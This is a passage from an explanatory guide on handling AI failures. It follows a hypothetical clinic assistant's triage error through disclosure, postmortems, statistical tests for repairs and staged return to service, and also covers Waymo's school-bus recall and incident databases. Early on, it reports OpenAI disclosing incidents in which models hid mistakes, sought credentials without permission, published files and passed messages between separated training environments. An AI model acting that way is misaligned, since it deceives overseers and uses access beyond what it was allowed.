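| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed target |

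OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. It may also delay details for security or legal reasons, or to meet its obligations when reporting flaws to others. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. The process is supposed to favour disclosure when an incident's importance is uncertain.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents on the same day, in which its models hid mistakes, looked for login credentials without permission, put files on the public internet or exchanged messages between training environments meant to be separate. Wheatley writes that all six happened within the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, almost a year before. The two accounts also differ on who can report, with Wheatley describing a framework for users and Fried and Sabin one for employees. The appeal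 procedure fits Fried and Sabin's version better, because only an employee would know that reviewers had overruled a report.

OpenAI's fastest track has a target of six business days, or eight to ten calendar days, which is quicker than the 15 days California allows. Its 12-business-day target is 16 to 18 calendar days. OpenAI's reports go to the public, while the reports required by law go to officials. But cases involving third parties, which matter most to outsiders, generally have no target. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been such a case.

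The appeal also has a weakness, because the people who make the final decision have the most to lose from bad publicity. If British Columbia's account of the Tumbler Ridge case is true, OpenAI's leaders had already overruled their own reviewers, and an appeal to them would have changed nothing. A director from outside the company or an independent panel would be a better last resort. The targets also don't help with incidents that no employee notices. For example, OpenAI learned from outsiders about both the Hugging Face break-in and the public exposure of its wiki posts.

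### What can go wrong with early notice

The most common reason to wait is to get the explanation right. Early explanations are often wrong. For example, an OpenAI employee blamed ChatGPT's flattery on a phrase in the prompt that turned out not to be the cause. If the clinic announced at 9:15 that its supplier's model was faulty, other clinics might switch off assistants that were working properly, while the two practices with the same prompt might wait for the supplier to act.

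This is a good reason to leave the cause out of the first notice, but not to delay the notice. At 9:15 the clinic can describe what happened to the father, without naming him, and add that it does not yet know why it happened. Later notices should be dated and openly correct earlier ones, so that readers can tell which version is current.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. The best argument for caution is that a hurried statement, written before anyone has checked the logs, can be used in court years later as an admission. A small clinic could lose its insurance cover or its business over a fault that turned out to be someone else's. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance helps with regulators, but a patient's lawyer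 can still ask a court to draw its own conclusions from the report.

Saying too little also creates legal risks. Cruise, for example, paid fines for incomplete disclosure. Under the AI Act, authorities deciding on a fine must consider whether the company reported the problem itself and what it did to limit the harm. The clinic can reduce the remaining risk by asking a lawyer to approve a template in advance. The template should stick to facts and instructions, and staff should not need a lawyer's permission to send it when patients are in danger.

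The usual compromise for security incidents is to announce them promptly but keep the method secret until the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw. Authorities can have the full account earlier, because the AI Act obliges them to protect trade secrets and security information. The compromise works less well if the flaw has no fix, because the method could then stay secret indefinitely, while operators of similar systems would still need enough detail to restrict what their own systems can do.

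A company that reports a failure to the authorities quickly still needs to tell patients. Under Article 73, a company can take up to 15 days to report a serious injury, and the authority then has seven days to act. If the clinic left its assistant running and waited for the authority to act, the assistant could give dangerous advice to 44 more patients in those 22 days.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

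The best argument for compulsory reporting is that voluntary disclosure penalises honest companies. OpenAI published six incidents and got headlines about them. A competitor with 60 could have published none and looked safer. If every company has to report, customers and regulators can compare them more fairly. The European Commission (2025) adds that reports let authorities order corrections in time, which matters when the company responsible would prefer to wait.

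Authorities can also demand answers that a company would not volunteer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since. By contrast, Waymo at first refused to tell California's regulator how many of its cars had stalled. But a legal duty does not guarantee a complete report. An open letter that Uuk describes warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

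The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it can cover failures legislators did not foresee. The wiki posts met no legal definition of a reportable incident, but other agent developers had good reason to want to know about them. Engineers may also describe a near miss more frankly if they are not writing for a regulator who can fine them. A legal threshold can discourage disclosure, because a company can defend its silence by pointing out that the incident fell just short of it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

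These arguments apply to different kinds of failure. When a system has seriously hurt someone, the company has the strongest motive to say nothing, and the harm is fairly easy to define in law, so reporting should be compulsory whether or not the company trained the model. Near misses are much more common and harder to define. A duty to report all of them could overwhelm an authority, much as unnecessary alerts overwhelm the clinic's nurses. Voluntary reporting is a reasonable start for near misses, though a company can abandon its promise to report once the reports become embarrassing. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes its process will inform shared standards and regulation.

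## How do organisations learn from a failure, and when may the system return to service?

By Tuesday afternoon the clinic's assistant is answering messages about appointments again, while nurses answer every message that mentions a symptom. The clinic must decide what to change so that the next failure does less harm, and how much evidence it needs before the assistant answers messages about symptoms again.

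### Writing the postmortem

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow from it. The clinic's postmortem should include a timeline, the number of patients affected and how staff found the failure. Each change needs a deadline and a person responsible. The responders should write the postmortem within a week or two, while they still remember what they believed at each point.

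Many software companies write blameless postmortems, which assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. They do this so that people will speak openly. The engineer who merged the clinic's two prompts knows things that no log contains, perhaps that the two files had almost identical names. If she expects to lose her job, she will keep quiet, and the next engineer may make the same mistake. A blameless postmortem still describes what she did, but it also explains why it looked right to her.

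This protection covers honest mistakes, not hiding a failure or deleting logs. Managers can also misuse it. A postmortem that avoids all criticism might leave out who postponed using the clinic's filter for urgent messages, and why.

### One root cause or several conditions?

Investigators have long disagreed about whether to look for a single root cause. A popular way to find one is to keep asking why. The father waited because the assistant told him to. The assistant told him to because its prompt classed tightness as routine. The prompt classed it that way because an engineer had merged an old prompt into it, and she did that because she overlooked one line. The chain ends with the engineer's carelessness, so the obvious remedy is to tell engineers to pay more attention.

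The clinic learns more if it also asks why nobody noticed the bad advice for six days. The hourly tests used only plain terms such as "chest pain", the filter was not in use, and nurses learned about urgent patients mainly through the assistant. All three conditions allowed the bad advice to continue, although none of them produced it. The resilience engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda takes the same view in a conference talk, summarised in QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026). She argues that failures in complex systems usually result from many things going right, changing and interacting in unexpected ways.

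A good argument for looking for a root cause is that engineers can test it. When the clinic's engineers removed the physiotherapy line, the bad replies stopped. Nobody can test a condition like "the team was short of time" as cleanly. A postmortem that lists 15 conditions may also lead to 15 small tasks that nobody finishes.

The choice depends on whether the next failure will resemble the last one. If the same line could return, removing it and adding a test is the right repair. But according to Anthropic's two postmortems, the company strengthened the parts that had failed, and the next faults appeared elsewhere. The clinic should therefore fix the trigger the same day, then spend most of its effort on the two or three conditions that would let a different trigger cause the same harm.

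Huerta Granda notes that AI makes this harder, because models, prompts and permissions may have changed by the time anyone acts on the findings. This is another reason to work on the conditions behind the failure, which can persist through such changes. If the clinic rewrites its prompt next month, the unused filter will still be off unless someone switches it on.

### Strong and weak remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how far they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The clinic's options, from strongest to weakest, might be:

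| Remedy | At the clinic | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Nurses permanently answer every message that mentions a symptom | A patient describes a symptom in words that are not on the list |
| Add an engineered barrier | The filter sends possibly urgent messages to a nurse, whatever the assistant replies | The filter misses one urgent message in ten |
| Change a procedure | A nurse approves every change to the prompt | She is busy and approves a change without reading it |
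| Remind staff | An email asks engineers to check merged prompts for old instructions | People forget it, and new engineers never receive it |

Weak remedies are popular because they take little effort. The email takes five minutes to write, while the first option takes 20 hours of nurses' time a day. Suppose a line like this one gets into the prompt twice a year and harms 12 patients each time, or 24 a year. If the email halves the number of such mistakes, 12 patients a year still get dangerous advice that nobody corrects. If the filter lets nurses correct nine in ten of the bad replies within minutes, that number falls to 2.4 patients a year.

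The ranking is a rule of thumb about types of remedy. A badly built barrier can be less effective than a careful procedure, so the clinic has to test whatever it builds.

### How many clean cases show that a repair worked?

Suppose the repaired assistant handles n urgent messages without a mistake. If it really mishandles a share p of them, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The clinic can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot rule out is the solution of

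(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 14 clean cases, the failure rate could still be almost 20%. Showing that the assistant mishandles fewer than 1% of urgent messages takes about 300 clean cases, or 30 days of live traffic at ten urgent messages a day.

An assistant can fail this test even if its failure rate is within the limit. One that mishandles 0.5% of urgent messages has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. The clinic could decide in advance to allow one mistake in a longer trial of about 475 cases, which would support the same conclusion. It must not restart the count after each mistake, because even an assistant that fails 1% of the time would eventually handle 300 cases in a row correctly, after about 1,900 cases on average.

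The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- **Someone checks every case.** A message counts as clean if a nurse has read the reply and found it safe, not merely if nobody complained. If the clinic counts only the nine urgent messages a day that its filter finds, it learns nothing about the tenth, which may have the unusual wording that confuses the assistant.
- **The cases are independent.** Suppose the engineers write 30 test messages and send each one ten times. If the assistant always treats the same wording in the same way, they have 30 cases instead of 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%.
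- **Future messages resemble the ones in the trial.** Replaying old messages is a good way to check that a known fault has gone. But the engineers chose their repair with those messages in front of them, so success on them says little about a patient who describes chest pain in a new way. A trial in July also says little about the messages that arrive in January.
- **The system stays the same.** A new model or prompt partway through the 30 days makes the earlier cases weaker evidence. Freezing all changes for a month has its own costs, since it also delays other repairs. A talk by two Netflix engineers at the same conference as Huerta Granda's had the subtitle "Why Stopping Deployments Doesn't Stop Failures".

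A failure rate of 1% would still mean one mishandled urgent patient every ten days. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need 3,000 urgent cases without a failure, which would take 300 days. It cannot show that level of safety by testing the assistant alone, so it also needs the filter and the nurses.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo repaired the software and recalled it, but the violations continued.

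Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. The cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo noticed the first such case itself on 22 September.

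On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First case that Waymo later traces to the fault |
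| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a repair outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The repair reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district complains of 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
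| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

The cars stayed on the road for the 56 days between the first known case and the end of the repair. The recall had no effect on how the cars drove, because Waymo filed it 23 days after the last car had received the new software.

Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo that its cars were averaging 1.5 school bus violations a week. Five had happened after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo said that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not have the update until the 17th. But the rollout only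 began on 5 November, so Waymo's assurance came too early.

Later violations are harder to explain away. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, the day before Waymo's safety board decided on the recall. By mid-January the total in Austin had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Allowing for holidays, the five new violations happened in about five weeks of term. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect seven or eight, but five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four, so the count can't show whether the repair helped.

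In early December Waymo had tested two cars in a car park with seven of the district's buses. Such a test can reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If a car wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped buses, a hundred trials have a 90% chance of missing the fault.

### A different cause, the same hazard

The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

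The NTSB had given only a preliminary account and was still looking for the probable cause when a trade magazine ran the story as *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). "Human error" also leaves out several conditions. One wrong answer from a remote worker was enough to send the car past the bus. Four other vehicles had already driven past before the worker replied, which may have made the bus look inactive. A reminder to remote workers would be a weak remedy, but Waymo could require a second worker to confirm before any car passes a stopped bus.

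Waymo's repair could therefore have fixed the August fault without removing the hazard of a car passing a bus while children cross the road. The recall report also may not have covered every earlier violation. It linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to go further and take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm on school days, a total of more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused because it considered its repairs sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

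Waymo could also point out that human drivers break this law far more often. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But human drivers also meet far more buses, so the totals alone do not show who is safer. The district replied that about 98% of the drivers it cites never get a second citation (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Comparing Waymo's whole fleet with a single driver is unfair to Waymo, because the fleet meets many more buses. The district still has a point, since all the cars run the same software and Waymo can correct them together.

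Waymo chose a stronger remedy for a later problem. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it kept its cars off freeways until it had a final repair, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Avoiding freeways is easier than avoiding school buses, because a car can usually take another road. Still, Waymo's decision shows it can withdraw part of its service while it works on a repair.

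### Did the repair work?

A year after the repair, the question is still open. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it is now examining the repair and the causes of the later incidents. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

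NHTSA's finding that most of the violations came after the repair may sound worse than it is, because the period after the repair is much longer. If the cars averaged 1.5 violations a week for nine weeks before the repair and 0.5 a week for 30 weeks of term afterwards, 15 of the roughly 29 violations would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders cannot check the real figures because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

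Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and part of the time since March fell in the summer holidays. The reply also lacks the number of stopped buses the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every car, what role remote workers played, and whether Waymo had taken any cars off the road after an incident. NHTSA could use the number of encounters before and after the repair to calculate how much the failure rate fell, if at all.

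### Conditions for return

The clinic should set its conditions before anyone is impatient to switch the assistant back on. It could require all of the following:

- The old version still fails on the father's message and the new one doesn't, so the engineers know that their test can detect the fault.
- The nurses have tried to reach every affected patient.
- At least one strong remedy, such as the filter, is running and has passed a test.
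- Staff have practised switching to the fallback.
- The senior nurse, who did not build the repair, has seen the evidence and agrees.

A system that meets these conditions can return in stages. An example of this staged approach is a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

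The 3/n rule shows how low an error rate each stage could establish. If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the first 500 are all correct, the limit falls to 0.6%. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but not for chest pain.

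The clinic could use the same pattern for messages that mention a symptom, with stages based on urgent cases and not on total messages:

| Stage | What the assistant does | What nurses check | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts replies | Every draft, before a nurse sends it | After 300 urgent messages with no dangerous draft, or about 30 days |
| 2 | Sends replies itself | Every reply, within five minutes | After another 300 urgent messages with no dangerous reply |
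| 3 | Sends replies itself | The messages the filter selects, plus a random sample | Never, because these checks are permanent |

The first stage saves the nurses little time, but no patient gets an unchecked reply. If the assistant gives a dangerous reply in a later stage, it should go back to drafting replies until the team has found the cause. Without this rule, oversight can only loosen, even if results get worse.

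The clinic should keep adding invented bad drafts to the nurses' queue throughout. Otherwise it could mistake the nurses' inattention for a safe assistant.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Most organisations have too few serious failures to learn only from their own. Public databases collect reports of failures from many places. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news articles about AI incidents.

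Both databases are useful for finding examples. An engineer who plans to give an agent access to a database can read about PocketOS and check the permissions on her own tokens. But they rely heavily on journalists, who write about failures that are dramatic, visible or connected with a famous company. If nobody tells a journalist or submits a report about the clinic's 12 patients, neither database will include the case. The databases can also repeat journalists' mistakes, as the OECD's entry on PocketOS did with the "30-hour outage".

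Neither database records how often people use the systems, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from either. If incidents double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, though a chart of incidents would look alarming. Entries can also jump because journalists have become more interested in AI.

The count can be uncertain even for one company and one type of failure. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, but a November report in Claims Journal gave the number as six. The two counts may cover different periods.

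### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA's staff remove the names and publish warnings and anonymous reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

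AI has no close equivalent to aviation's confidential reporting system for near misses. A neutral organisation could collect near misses from clinics and warn others about prompt merges without naming anyone. But pilots have a personal reason to report, because doing so can help protect their licences. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to protect and may break a confidentiality agreement by reporting. Reports are also harder to anonymise when only one company makes the product.

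Aviation's reports are voluntary too, so they cannot show how common a problem is. But the industry also counts flights and hours flown, and can use those counts to calculate accident rates. AI companies would need to publish similar figures, such as the number of conversations or completed tasks, before anyone could calculate failure rates for AI.

### Do postmortems and drills prevent repeat failures?

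The best evidence that reviews improve performance comes from outside AI. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who reviewed their own work after a task or exercise performed about 25% better on average than people who did not. The study measured performance rather than repeat failures, and a discussion straight after a task differs from a report that engineers may never read.

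Drills have stronger evidence in one area of medicine. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott et al., 2008) studied births at a British hospital in which the baby's shoulder became stuck. After the hospital began practical training for all its maternity staff, the share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared births before and after the training began, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement. The training also covered one well-understood emergency, whereas AI failures vary much more.

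For AI-based systems, the evidence is mostly case histories, and they are not encouraging. In May 2025, xAI promised better checks on Grok's prompt. Two months later, outdated instructions reached the chatbot by another route. Waymo fixed one cause of its school bus violations and then had another violation. Neither case shows that the reviews were useless, because nobody knows how many failures they prevented.

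A single organisation can hardly measure this itself. If the clinic averages one serious failure every two years, it would need six years without one to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. It can measure the results of drills much sooner. Twice a year, a colleague could phone with an invented story like the daughter's, while engineers hide 12 mishandled messages in a copy of the inbox. The clinic could then record how long someone takes to stop the assistant and how many of the 12 patients the nurses find.
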